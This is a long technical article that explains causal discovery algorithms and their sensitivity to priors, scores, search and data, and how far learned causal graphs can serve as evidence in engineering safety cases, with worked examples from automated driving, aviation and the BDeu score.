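# Learned Causal Graphs as Safety Evidence: How Far They Depend on Priors, Scores, Search and Data

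## What is a learned causal graph, and what is a safety case?

A causal graph is a diagram of what causes what. Each point stands for a variable, such as the weather or the state of a sensor, and an arrow from A to B means that A directly causes B. The arrows never form a loop, so the diagram is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Experts can draw a causal graph from what they know. A learned causal graph is one that an algorithm infers from data. This process is called causal discovery or, in much of the literature, structure learning.

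A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety engineers have begun to use learned causal graphs to find hazards, choose tests and estimate risk, so these graphs could become evidence in safety cases. But two analysts with the same data can get different graphs, because every algorithm has settings that someone must choose. How far a safety case can rely on a graph depends on how much those choices affect the result.

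### A driving example

A causal graph for an automated car might have four yes-or-no variables for each drive: fog, sensor dropout (the forward sensor briefly returns nothing), late braking and collision. Suppose that fog causes dropout, dropout causes late braking, and late braking causes collisions. Fog also causes late braking directly, because it blurs the picture even from a working sensor. The graph shows each of these four direct effects as an arrow. Leaving out an arrow is also a claim about causes. Without an arrow from fog to collision, the graph implies that fog leads to collisions only through late braking. An engineer might well dispute that, because roads can be wet in fog and a car can skid on them even if it brakes on time.

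Here are invented counts for 1,000 drives, with far more late braking than any real car would show:

| Conditions | Drives | Drives with late braking |
|---|---|---|
| Fog, dropout | 100 | 60 |
| Fog, no dropout | 100 | 40 |
| Clear, dropout | 40 | 8 |
| Clear, no dropout | 760 | 38 |

Late braking occurred on 68 of the 140 drives with a dropout (49%) and on 78 of the 860 without one (9.1%). Statisticians write such figures as P(Y|X), the probability of Y among cases where X happens to hold.

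Now suppose engineers fit a second sensor, so that dropout never occurs. Late braking will not fall to 9.1%. The drives without a dropout were mostly drives in clear weather, and a second sensor does nothing about the fog. The right prediction keeps fog at 200 drives in 1,000 and applies the no-dropout rates to each kind of weather: 40% of 200 plus 5% of 800 makes 120 drives, or 12%. The notation for this is P(Y|do(X)), where "do" means that someone sets X from outside and its usual causes no longer determine it. With fog as Z, the only common cause of dropout and late braking, the formula is

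P(Y | do(X=x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X=x, Z=z) · P(Z=z).

The ordinary conditional probability has P(Z=z | X=x) in place of the last term but is otherwise the same. Before the change, late braking occurred on 14.6% of drives. The second sensor therefore reduces late braking by 2.6 percentage points, less than half the 5.5 points we would expect from the raw comparison.

*A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (Kitson, Constantinou and colleagues, 2021) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's names for these two kinds of question, seeing and doing. Pearl's third level, imagining, covers questions about what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different. We can use a graph to answer questions about doing only if its arrows stand for causes. Without that assumption, the graph is a compact description of which variables are associated. Statisticians call it a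 Bayesian network once it has probabilities attached. We can still use it to make predictions, but it doesn't justify claims about what a second sensor would achieve.

### Independence and equivalence classes

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, knowing one of them doesn't help predict the other. In the driving graph, fog and collision are conditionally independent given late braking, so among drives where the car braked late, collisions are as common in fog as in clear weather. These patterns are the main thing a causal graph implies about data collected without intervention. They are less informative than one might hope, as an example with three variables shows.

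In the chain dropout → late braking → collision, dropout and collision are associated across the records, but not among drives with the same braking. The fork dropout ← late braking → collision, in which late braking causes both of the others, makes no engineering sense but implies the same pattern. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, show why with a line of algebra. If a, b and c are the three variables in order, the chain gives the joint probability as P(a)·P(b|a)·P(c|b). By Bayes' rule, P(a)·P(b|a) equals P(b)·P(a|b), so the same distribution is also P(b)·P(a|b)·P(c|b), which is the fork. Applying the rule again gives the reversed chain, from collision to dropout.

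In a collider, two arrows meet at the middle variable, as in dropout → late braking ← worn brake pads. Suppose that each cause is present on 10% of drives, independently of the other, and that the car brakes late exactly when at least one is present. Across all drives, a dropout is equally likely whether the pads are worn or sound. Among late-braking drives, a dropout is certain if the pads were sound but has only a 10% chance if they were worn. A collider therefore implies that the two causes are independent overall but dependent within a single value of the middle variable, a pattern that no chain or fork can produce.

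Verma and Pearl turned this into a general test. Two causal graphs imply the same independences if and only if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not linked to each other. Graphs that pass the test form an equivalence class, and independence patterns alone cannot distinguish between its members. A class is usually drawn as a mixed graph, with an arrow where a link has the same direction in every member and a plain line where its direction varies.

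Kitson and colleagues count 543 possible DAGs on four variables. The equivalence class of the driving graph contains eight of them, including the true one, and none of the four arrows points the same way in all eight. The predicted effect of the second sensor also varies within the class. The sensor would reduce late braking to 9.1% if dropout caused fog, but leave the rate at 14.6% if late braking caused dropout. All eight graphs fit the 1,000 drives equally well. Anyone can rule out the seven wrong ones here, because a sensor fault does not cause fog, late braking does not make a sensor drop out, and a collision does not precede the braking. With less familiar variables, the analyst may have no such knowledge to add.

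### Three families of algorithm

The oldest family tests for independence, and its standard example is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, describe it in two phases. PC first links every pair of variables. It then tests each linked pair for independence, first without conditioning on other variables, then given one, then given two, and deletes the link as soon as some set of variables makes the pair independent. On the driving data, with enough drives, the first round of tests deletes nothing. The second deletes fog–collision and dropout–collision, because each pair is independent given late braking. The second phase looks for colliders. If X and Y are each linked to Z but not to each other, and Z was not in the set that separated them,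 both arrows must point to Z. Further rules then direct any remaining line if the opposite direction would create a loop or a new collider. In the driving example late braking was in the separating set, so PC stops with four plain lines, which is the correct equivalence class.

Each deletion depends on a statistical test with a threshold, conventionally 0.05, which Kitson and colleagues call arbitrary. Averin and colleagues see the audit trail as an advantage, since anyone can trace a missing link to the test that removed it. That is attractive for safety work, but the decision can still be wrong, and a link deleted by mistake early on can cause errors in later steps.

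The second family scores candidate graphs and searches for one with a high score. *Learning Equivalence Classes of Bayesian-Network Structures* (Chickering, 2002) separates the score function, which measures how well a graph fits the data, from the search. Common scores include BIC, which rewards fit and penalizes every extra parameter, and BDeu, a Bayesian score for discrete data. The search is necessary because the number of possible graphs grows very quickly with the number of variables. Eight variables already allow about 784 billion DAGs. Hill climbing, the simplest search, usually starts from a graph with no arrows, tries every addition, removal or reversal of a single arrow, makes the change that raises the score most, and repeats until no change helps. It can stop at a graph that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) moves between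 whole equivalence classes, adding links until the score stops rising and then removing links until it stops rising again. *Optimal Structure Identification With Greedy Search* (Chickering, 2002) proves that GES reaches the right class with unlimited data, provided that some DAG matches the independences exactly. Hybrid methods, which *A Survey on Federated Causal Discovery and Inference* (2026) treats as a separate class, use independence tests to reduce the number of candidate graphs and then a score to choose among the rest.

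Methods in the third family assume a form for the equations or the noise, which lets some of them distinguish between graphs in the same equivalence class. LiNGAM, which Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006) introduced in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*, assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, and that the noise is not Gaussian (bell-shaped). For example, if y is twice x plus such noise, a line fitted to predict y from x leaves only the noise, which is independent of x. A line fitted to predict x from y leaves errors that are uncorrelated with y but still depend on it, and this difference shows that x causes y. If the noise is Gaussian, the difference disappears and the method cannot distinguish x → y from y → x.

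NOTEARS belongs partly to the second family and partly to the third. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, present it as a score-based method, but the version they develop also fixes linear equations. It puts the strength of every possible arrow into a matrix W and minimises

(1/2n)·‖X − XW‖² + λ·‖W‖₁, subject to tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0,

where X is the table of data, n the number of rows and d the number of variables. The first term measures prediction error and the second penalises arrows. In the constraint, W∘W is W with each entry squared, and the left-hand side adds up the weighted loops of every length, so it is zero only if the graph has none. Ordinary numerical optimisation can then replace the search through graphs. The user still sets λ, and also the strength below which an arrow does not count.

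A definite arrow from this third family can look more certain than it is. *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery* (2026), a review of methods that assume a form for the equations, found that measuring uncertainty, controlling errors and diagnosing failed assumptions have received little attention.

### What has to be true for the graph to be right

*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) sets out the usual assumptions under which many algorithms recover the right equivalence class from infinite data. One is the causal Markov condition, which connects the graph to the data by assuming that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it does not directly or indirectly cause. The other assumptions are easier to understand through examples of how they can fail on the road.

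PC assumes that there is no hidden common cause. Suppose an overloaded onboard computer both drops sensor data and delays the brakes, but nobody logs its load. PC will then link dropout to late braking even if neither affects the other. A related algorithm called FCI allows for hidden common causes and marks the ends of a link as undetermined where the data fit more than one possibility, but it needs many more tests and produces a less definite graph.

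The graph must have no cycles. Braking changes the gap to the car ahead, and the gap in turn affects braking, so the analyst needs separate variables for each quantity at successive moments.

Faithfulness requires that every independence in the data comes from the graph, not from effects that happen to cancel. For example, fog might raise the risk of collision through late braking and lower it by exactly as much because the car slows down. Fog and collision would then be independent in the records even though fog causes collisions, and a method that relies on independence tests would delete a link or misplace an arrow. Exact cancellation is rare, but near-cancellation can also mislead a test on a finite sample. LiNGAM does not need this assumption, and Zheng and colleagues report that the least-squares score in NOTEARS does not either. Both methods depend instead on assumptions about the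 form of their equations.

Most algorithms also need independent records, all from the same process. Driving logs can easily violate either requirement. Ten thousand video frames from one foggy morning are closer to one observation than to ten thousand, and a software update halfway through the logging period changes the process that generates the records.

Shimizu and colleagues say that tests on observational data can expose some violations of their method's assumptions but can never fully confirm that the assumptions hold, and that only controlled experiments can verify a causal model. Averin and colleagues add the requirement that the independence tests give the right answers, which they consider arguably the most fragile in practice. It also depends most on the analyst, who picks the test and the threshold.

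### Claim, argument and evidence

The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. In the standard, a claim is a true-or-false statement that a well-defined property stays within limits, together with limits on how uncertain that may be. An argument leads from the evidence to the claim and states its assumptions explicitly, so that an outsider can audit it. A safety case is an argument of this kind whose top claim is about safety.

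For the most capable AI systems, the top claim might be "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable risk", an example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). That paper points out that people usually can't assert such a claim outright, so they need to ask how much confidence it deserves. Engineers also collect defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them, and must answer each one in the argument.

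Suppose we claim that the car, with the second sensor, will brake late on fewer than 10% of drives. The evidence is the log of 1,000 drives, and the argument relies on a causal graph. An analyst who leaves fog out of the graph, or reverses the arrow from fog to dropout, predicts late braking on 9.1% of drives, so the claim holds. Treating fog as a common cause of dropout and late braking raises the prediction to 12%, and the claim fails. "Fog may cause both the dropouts and the late braking" is therefore a defeater, and we cannot resolve it from the log without some assumption about which way the arrows point.

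### From raw records to a finished graph

Between the log files and the graph, an analyst has to settle at least the following:

- which records to keep (every drive, or only those that ended in an incident), what counts as one record, and what to do about missing values;
- which variables to include, and how to cut a continuous quantity such as visibility into categories;
- which arrows to require or forbid on the strength of expert knowledge or time order, and, for a Bayesian score, what prior to place on graphs and probabilities;
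- which family of algorithm to use, and so which assumptions to accept;
- which independence test and threshold to use, or which score function and penalty;
- how to search, from what starting graph, with what limit on the number of causes per variable, and with the columns of the data in what order;
- whether to report the single highest-scoring graph, its whole equivalence class, or a summary of many runs;
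- whether to read the arrows as causes at all.

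## Where do causal graphs enter safety work today?

How much the priors, scores, search and data matter depends on what the graph is for. Safety engineers use causal graphs to suggest hazards, choose tests, diagnose faults, provide a number for a risk estimate, or justify leaving a factor out. Experts draw some of these graphs, algorithms learn others, and sometimes an algorithm fills in what the experts have left open.

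### Suggesting hazards

A suggested hazard is something to investigate. If an algorithm draws an arrow from fog to sensor dropout, an engineer can put the sensor in a fog chamber and see whether it drops out. Testing a wrong arrow wastes some time, but no one would take the arrow as evidence that the car is safe.

*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, University of York, 2026) proposes a formal model of the conditions under which a system can operate safely, covering both its surroundings and its internal state. The model combines causal dependencies with probabilities and logical constraints in a form that a machine can verify. The paper uses examples from automated driving to analyse hazards and derive safety requirements, and suggests using the model to monitor a system while it runs. The abstract describes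 a way to write down causal knowledge but mentions no algorithm for learning it. Zou (2026) explains in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that the motivation is the difference between seeing and doing.

In aviation, *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) is mainly about using language models to write hazard scenarios from incident reports, but it compares this approach with three methods that each use an algorithm to learn a DAG linking possible causes to the type of accident. To make up a new accident, each method picks an accident type and a number of causes at random, chooses causes with a probability proportional to their learned strength, and gives each one a value from the records. A factor with no learned strength never appears in a scenario, so these methods can't suggest a hazard that the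 algorithm missed.

Medical researchers also use learned graphs as a source of hypotheses. *Causal discovery and inference in COVID-19* describes 50 runs of an algorithm, each on a random 90% of the data. The researchers kept the links that appeared in at least 80% of the runs, then examined selected ones with separate statistical analyses. *Causal insights into gestational diabetes mellitus* combines the output of 20 algorithms on 1,808 samples to look for causes of maternal trauma and of newborns' admission to intensive care. The algorithms disagreed so much that the researchers kept arrows that appeared in as few as four of the 20 graphs. The field has no standard method, and one review, *Causal Discovery in Observational Medical Research*, covers more than two dozen algorithms. In drug safety, researchers sometimes set the direction of the arrows in advance, as in *Causal Inference of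 Adverse Drug Events in Pulmonary Arterial Hypertension*, where they run from drugs to adverse events.

### Choosing tests

Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025), in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, tested CARLA, a popular driving simulator. One property a tester might check is that the model of car has no effect on how many traffic rules it breaks. The tester draws a causal graph by hand, and software uses it to work out which other variables to adjust for, as we adjusted for fog in the driving example. The tester can then reuse logs from earlier runs instead of setting up a controlled experiment for every property. This saves time, since the simulated drives took about 13 minutes on average and the longest took over two hours.

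An algorithm can also draw the graph. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) learns one for each driving scenario and uses it to choose tests. A missing arrow in such a graph is worse than an extra one, which mostly wastes simulator time. If an arrow is missing, the tester may never try a dangerous combination of conditions, or may fail to adjust for a common cause and pass a system that should have failed.

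### Diagnosing faults

Algorithms seem to build causal graphs most often in fault diagnosis. Machines produce plenty of sensor readings and alarms, and a technician can check a diagnosis by inspecting the part.

But much of the evidence comes from simulations. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) applies five discovery algorithms to the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used as a benchmark. A graph of all 52 variables was too tangled to interpret, so the researchers cut it to ten, and two of those mattered in all five graphs. *LMT* (2026) learns a graph from the text of alarm messages, again for a simulated plant. An arrow from the feed unit to the reactor suggests that feed alarms tend to come before reactor alarms. This helps operators decide which alarm to look at first, but a power dip that reached the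 feed unit before the reactor would produce the same order even if the feed unit had no effect on the reactor. In shipping, *SeaCausal-FL* (2026) reports better fault diagnosis than the other causal models it compares, on partly synthetic data calibrated to real data. The synthetic part lets the researchers compare the learned graph with the true one, which they could not do on a working ship.

The choice of algorithm can decide whether there is a usable graph. *A comprehensive study on causal discovery between degradation paths* (2026) compares several algorithms on data about wear in turbofan engines. A variant of PC found 18 links and GES found 12 of the same links, but neither could determine the direction of any link. LiNGAM and NOTEARS variants gave no useful result. Most of the links agreed with what engineers already knew. Undirected links can still help a technician decide where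 to look, though they don't show which part began to wear first.

*Graphical Causal Reasoning for Root Cause Analysis in Cloud Networks* (2026) uses 25,474 real fault incidents from six months of network events. The researchers tested 76,595 pairs of variables to see whether one helps predict later values of the other, and the resulting graph has 1,989 arrows. Many of these matched expert knowledge. The graph contains loops, so it is not a DAG, and the formula for P(Y|do(X)) doesn't apply to it without further work. Work in aerospace is at an earlier stage. *Causal Inference for Root Cause Analysis in Safety-Critical Engineering Systems* describes early prototypes that combine causal methods with engineering knowledge. Validation on data from a civil engine programme is still to come.

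A similar use is to explain a prediction. Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026) predict whether a nearby car is about to change lanes in *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving*. Experts first rule out physically implausible arrows, and an algorithm then learns the graph. The system can trace a likely lane change back to a short time to collision, and trace that back to the difference in speed that produced it. In the last three seconds before the car crosses the line, the system's average F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) is above 95%. But a model can predict well with some of its arrows reversed, and Manzour and colleagues say they don't claim definitive real-world causality.

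### Supplying a number for a risk estimate

Estimating risk requires much more of the graph than diagnosing a fault does. The arrows have to point the right way, the graph has to include the common causes, and the strengths of the effects have to be about right. Mistakes are also less likely to be caught. A technician given a wrong diagnosis will find that the suspected part works, but nobody can tell by inspecting a car that its real failure rate is ten times the estimate.

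The clearest case with a learned graph comes from aviation. *Causal modeling and risk assessment of runway excursion events* (2026) analyses flight-recorder data from 1,345 Boeing 737-700 flights to study how aircraft leave the runway. A predictive model selects the important variables, a version of LiNGAM infers the arrows between them, and a Bayesian network uses the arrows to estimate probabilities. One calculation made normal approaches to touchdown more common and long, floating ones rarer, changing the shares by 1 to 1.5%. The estimated probability of a severely excessive landing distance fell from 11.7% to 10.0%. That is a big drop for such a small change, and it depends on the learned arrows. The findings remained stable when the flights were resampled and noise was added, but neither check would reveal a common cause missing from the graph. For example, if a tailwind both lengthened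 the float and used up runway in other ways, training pilots to float less would reduce the risk by less than the calculation suggests.

Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, prefer to have experts draw the graph's arrows and to use data only for the probabilities. They argue that an expert's graph is easier to defend as causal, whereas experts' probability estimates are prone to bias. Their first example is a camera that misses 5.5% of objects. Detection is better in bright scenes, but mainly because those scenes are usually sunny. An engineer who ignored the weather would brighten every image and raise the miss rate to 5.66%. Using the causal calculation, the engineer would instead choose medium brightness, which lowers the rate to 5.39%.

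They then compare a causal network with a fault tree, the diagram safety engineers traditionally use to break a failure down into combinations of simpler events. Their invented perception system has two sensors, and four conditions can impair it: small objects, distant objects, dense traffic, and occlusion, where something blocks the view. The fault tree treats the four as independent. In the causal network, dense traffic makes occlusion more likely and also impairs the second sensor directly. This changes the estimate of how much eliminating occlusion would help. The ordinary conditional probabilities suggest that misses would fall by a factor of 2.5, but the causal calculation gives a factor of 2, because dense traffic would still impair the second sensor. A fault tree can't show this difference because it has no common causes, so both calculations would give the same result.

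In nuclear power, the usual method is probabilistic risk assessment, which combines fault trees with event trees (diagrams of how an accident might unfold) to estimate how often serious accidents will happen. D’Souza and Cheng (2026), in *Causal Machine Learning for Risk Informed Decision Making in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, propose a workflow at Idaho National Laboratory for adding causal discovery to it:

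1. Collect operating data, simulation data and expert knowledge.
2. Use causal discovery to look for causal relationships in the data.
3. Estimate the size of the effects.
4. Have experts check whether the relationships make physical sense and whether the data suit the system.
5. Put the relationships that pass into the fault trees, event trees and risk figures, and repeat as new data arrive.

The workflow could reveal dependencies that the existing model lacks, or improve its estimates of how likely one failure makes another. D'Souza and Cheng want it to inform the fault tree, not replace it. They illustrate the third step with a simulated pump, but they choose the variables and the common cause themselves, so the example doesn't test the discovery step. *Advanced model-based risk reasoning on automatic railway level crossings* also combines experts with an algorithm, using the experts'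 constraints to stop it from learning unsuitable links.

### Justifying leaving a factor out

According to Foster and colleagues, an arrow from X to Y in a causal graph means that X may have a direct effect on Y, while a missing arrow means that X definitely has no direct effect on Y. A missing arrow is therefore the stronger claim. It is also easier to overlook, because a reviewer can see an arrow and ask about it but has to think of a missing one unprompted.

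A missing arrow in the perception system's graph could undermine a safety argument. Gansch and colleagues calculate that dense traffic multiplies misses by about 8 through the second sensor, but by only 1.2 through occlusion and the first sensor. An engineer could cite the 1.2 figure as a reason not to protect the first sensor against dense traffic. But the graph has no direct arrow from traffic to the first sensor. If spray from other cars also dirtied that sensor's lens, 1.2 would be too low, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

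Leaving out an arrow can also make a system look much safer. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors missed the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. After allowing for the small counts, Werling and colleagues estimate miss rates of about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the sensors fail independently, at least two of them miss about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Supporting that figure by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 stops without a failure, so assuming independence saves 99% of the testing.

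If heavy rain affects both of the weaker sensors, the third might miss 5% of the pedestrians that the second misses, instead of 0.3%. The failure rate would then rise almost tenfold, to about 1 in 10,000. The 1,000 encounters can't rule this out, because they contain only one miss by the second sensor. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, on the grounds that the sensors are a camera, a lidar and a radar. Their framework has a separate step for dependent performance.

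An algorithm may leave out an arrow because it has too little data. Engineers know that hardware errors cause lost packets in a cloud network, but the graph learned from 25,474 incidents has no such arrow, and the researchers suspect a shortage of data. They also excluded every pair of variables that never occurred together in an incident, so a rare combination could be dropped without being tested. Anyone who used the graph to rule out causes would miss hardware errors as a cause of lost packets.

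Analysts can also remove a factor before causal discovery begins. Both the chemical plant study and the runway study first select variables by how much they contribute to a prediction, which can discard a root cause. In the driving example, fog adds nothing to a prediction of collisions once we know whether the car braked late, so this selection might keep late braking and leave fog out of the graph.

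### Learned graphs in actual safety cases

There appears to be no public example of a safety case that relies on a learned causal graph. Companies rarely publish their safety cases in full, so private examples may exist, but the published work gives little reason to expect many. Gansch and colleagues postpone causal discovery until they have data from a real system. D'Souza and Cheng list regulatory acceptance as an unsolved problem. The runway study produces a risk figure from a learned graph, but offers it as guidance for pilot training and procedures, where a mistake would not by itself put an unsafe aircraft into service.

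The framework that Werling and colleagues describe did support the regulatory approval of BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. The engineers know the small network in the three-sensor example because they designed the sensors to feed the voting logic. They cannot read the effects of weather and traffic on the sensors from the design, so an algorithm might help there. Gansch and colleagues suggest using causal discovery to check parts of an expert's graph as well as to draw new ones. If the algorithm found a link that the expert had left out, that link would be a defeater, which the safety case would have to address.

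## How can the strength of a prior change the graph?

If an algorithm finds a link that the experts left out, someone should check whether it would find the same link under slightly different settings. One of the best-studied settings is the equivalent sample size, α, in the BDeu score. Like any Bayesian score, BDeu starts from a prior, which describes what the analyst believes before seeing the data. BDeu's prior works like α imaginary records spread evenly over every combination of values. Analysts use it when they have no particular opinion about the probabilities, but even an α that is small compared with thousands of real records can change which arrows appear in the graph.

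### How BDeu scores a graph

In the driving graph, late braking has two causes, fog and dropout. There are four combinations of these, and in each the car brakes either late or on time, which makes eight cells. BDeu adds α/8 imaginary drives to each cell, so a larger α pulls every estimate towards 50%. On the 40 clear drives with a dropout, the car braked late 8 times, or 20%. With α = 8, each cell gets one imaginary drive, so the estimate is 9 out of 42, or 21%. With α = 80, each cell gets ten, and the estimate is 18 out of 60, or 30%.

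In general, a variable with r possible values, whose causes have q combinations, gets α/(rq) imaginary records per cell. The score of a graph G on data D is

P(D | G, α) = Π_i Π_j { Γ(α/q_i) / Γ(α/q_i + N_ij) · Π_k [ Γ(α/(r_i q_i) + N_ijk) / Γ(α/(r_i q_i)) ] }.

Here i runs over the variables, j over the combinations of values of each variable's causes, and k over the variable's own values. N_ijk is the number of real records in a cell, and N_ij is the total for that combination of causes. The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions, and Γ(a + N)/Γ(a) equals a × (a + 1) × … × (a + N − 1).

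The formula can be read as a series of predictions, made one record at a time. The predicted probability of each variable's value is the number of imaginary and real records already in its cell, divided by the number already in all cells with the same combination of causes. The score is the product of these fractions. With α = 8, for example, the first clear drive with a dropout has a 1/2 chance of late braking. If that car brakes on time, the chance for the next such drive is 1/3. A graph scores well if it would have predicted the records well.

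An extra arrow splits the records into smaller groups. This improves the predictions if the groups really differ. Otherwise it makes them worse, because each group has fewer records for estimating its probabilities. BDeu therefore penalises complexity without a separate penalty term. It also gives every graph in an equivalence class the same score. Software usually works with the logarithm of the score. A difference of 5 in the natural logarithm means that the data are about 150 times as probable under one graph as under the other.

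### The same data, different graphs

*On Sensitivity of the MAP Bayesian Network Structure* (Silander, Kontkanen and Myllymäki, 2007) varied α on 20 standard data sets with 5 to 15 variables. The search always finds the highest-scoring graph, so any difference between graphs learned from the same data set comes from α alone.

The largest effect was in the Yeast data, which have 1,484 records and nine variables. As α rose from 2 × 10⁻²⁰ to 34,000, the number of arrows in the best graph took every possible value from 0 to 36. Nobody would choose such extreme values of α, but ordinary values also change the graph. On the Adult data, with 32,561 records, the best graph had 28, 29, 31 and 33 arrows at α = 2, 4, 8 and 16.

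The table shows the number of distinct graphs found at whole-number values of α for seven of the 20 data sets. Graphs in the same equivalence class count as one.

| Data set | Records | Variables | Graphs, α = 1 to 10 | Graphs, α = 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 625 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Yeast | 1,484 | 9 | 2 | 17 |
| Heart (Hungarian) | 294 | 14 | 6 | 30 |
| Breast cancer (Wisconsin) | 699 | 11 | 7 | 24 |
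| Page | 5,473 | 11 | 8 | 20 |
| Adult | 32,561 | 15 | 5 | 17 |
| Shuttle | 58,000 | 10 | 5 | 13 |

As α varied from 1 to 10, the median number of different graphs across the 20 data sets was five. Only Balance kept the same graph throughout. Shuttle has the most records and still gave five graphs, so more records did not guarantee a stable graph.

A larger α usually adds arrows, but not always. On data about post-operative patients, raising α from 50 to 55 reduced the number of arrows from 15 to 14. On the Thyroid data, raising α from 2 to 3 left all the links in place but moved a collider. Moving a collider could matter more than adding an arrow, because it can change which way other arrows point. An analyst who only counted arrows or compared links would not notice the change.

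### One arrow in the breast cancer data

The best graph for the Wisconsin data has 12 arrows at α = 1.00, 13 at α = 1.02 and 14 at α = 1.04. Silander and colleagues work through the arrow that appears at 1.02, which runs from a variable labelled V3 to another labelled V8. Each has three values. V8 already has one cause, V11, which has two values. These are the counts of V8's three values, without the arrow and with it:

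| | Without the arrow | With the arrow, for each value of V3 |
|---|---|---|
| V11 at its first value | (446, 12, 0) | (442, 11, 0), (2, 1, 0), (2, 0, 0) |
| V11 at its second value | (77, 105, 59) | (34, 29, 5), (22, 39, 12), (21, 37, 42) |

Adding the arrow changes the log score in two ways. There is a penalty for the new cells, which depends on α but not on the counts. At α = 1.00 it is −16.02 for each row of the table. There is also a gain that depends on the counts, 13.73 for the first row and 18.22 for the second. The total is

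2 × (−16.02) + 13.73 + 18.22 = −0.09,

so the best graph omits the arrow. At α = 1.02 the sum is

2 × (−15.94) + 13.68 + 18.22 = +0.02,

and the arrow appears.

In the second row, V3 clearly makes a difference, since V8 takes its third value in 42 of the 100 records in the last group but only 5 of the 68 in the first. In the first row, the arrow separates just five of the 458 records from the rest, yet the gain is 13.73. Most of this gain comes from empty cells. The penalty covers all nine new cells in the row, but there are no records to predict wrongly in an empty cell, so the gain includes a term that cancels that cell's share of the penalty. The arrow raises the number of empty cells in the row from one to four, and by the formula this increase accounts for about 9.7 of the 13.73 points.

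Empty cells also affect how fast the total changes with α. Raising α from 1.00 to 1.02 reduces the penalty by 0.16, but it also takes 0.05 off the amount that the empty cells cancel. The difference of 0.11 is just enough to add the arrow to the graph.

### Why a larger α usually adds arrows

Steck and Jaakkola (2002), in *On the Dirichlet Prior and Bayesian Regularization*, found that with enough data, the best graph loses its arrows as the prior's strength, α, approaches zero, until none are left. One might expect the opposite, with a stronger prior giving a simpler graph and a very weak one letting the data add many arrows.

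*Beyond Uniform Priors in Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (Scutari, 2017) reviews the rule behind this result. For very small α, the score of a graph is roughly proportional to α^d, where d is the number of cells that contain at least one record minus the number of combinations of causes that occur at least once. For V8 in the breast cancer data, d is 5 − 2 = 3 without the new arrow and 14 − 6 = 8 with it. The arrow therefore multiplies the score by a factor roughly proportional to α⁵, which approaches zero as α does. The rule is still fairly accurate at α = 1, where it predicts that a 2% increase in α will raise the log score of the arrow by about 5 × ln 1.02 = 0.10, compared with an actual increase of 0.11.

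With very little data, adding an arrow can lower d, and a small α then favours the arrow instead of counting against it. Suppose we have three drives, two in clear weather with normal braking and one in fog with late braking. Without an arrow from fog to late braking, d is 2 − 1 = 1. With the arrow, it is 2 − 2 = 0. The odds in favour of the arrow are about 3 to 1 at α = 1, but 200 to 1 at α = 0.01. Three drives are too few to justify that much confidence, so making α tiny is not a safe way to avoid false arrows.

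At the other extreme, a large α can produce arrows between unrelated variables. In an invented sample of 100 drives, two faults each occur 10 times, independently of each other. Both occur on 1 drive, only the first on 9, only the second on 9, and neither on 81. At α = 1, the odds are about 6 to 1 against an arrow between them. At α = 100, BDeu adds 25 imaginary drives to each cell, raising the counts to 26, 34, 34 and 106. In the combined counts, the second fault occurs on 43% of the drives that have the first and on 24% of the others. The odds are now about 28 to 1 in favour of an arrow, although the faults are independent in both the real and the imaginary records.

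Steck (2008), in *Learning the Bayesian Network Structure*, identified this mechanism and proved that it can create an association between independent variables only if both are skewed, meaning that some of their values are much more common than others. If either fault had occurred on exactly half of the drives, adding the imaginary drives would not have created an association.

*Learning networks determined by the ratio of prior and data* (Ueno, 2010) shows that the penalty on extra arrows depends on the ratio of real records to α. As α grows without limit, the penalty disappears and the highest-scoring graph links every pair of variables. In simulations with 1,000 records from a small network with skewed probabilities, BDeu found the correct graph in all 100 trials at α = 1 and in 47 at α = 100. At α = 1,000,000 it never found the correct graph, and it added 489 of a possible 500 wrong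 arrows.

The later paper *Robust learning Bayesian networks for prior belief* (Ueno, 2011) examines the part of the BDeu formula that contains α but no data. This part blocks arrows below about one imaginary record per cell and adds them above that point. The same α can be above that point for one variable and below it for another. With α = 10, a yes-or-no variable with no causes gets five imaginary records per cell, while one with five yes-or-no causes gets less than a sixth of a record per cell.

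Ueno concludes that the prior in BDeu represents a belief that all of a variable's values are equally likely, whatever the values of its causes, rather than ignorance. For example, a car would be as likely to brake late as on time in any weather, which few engineers would believe about a failure.

### Causes that explain nothing

According to *A Theoretical Analysis of the BDeu Scores in Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (Suzuki, 2016), a larger set of causes should not score higher than a smaller set it contains if the smaller set explains the variable at least as well, but BDeu can score the larger set higher.

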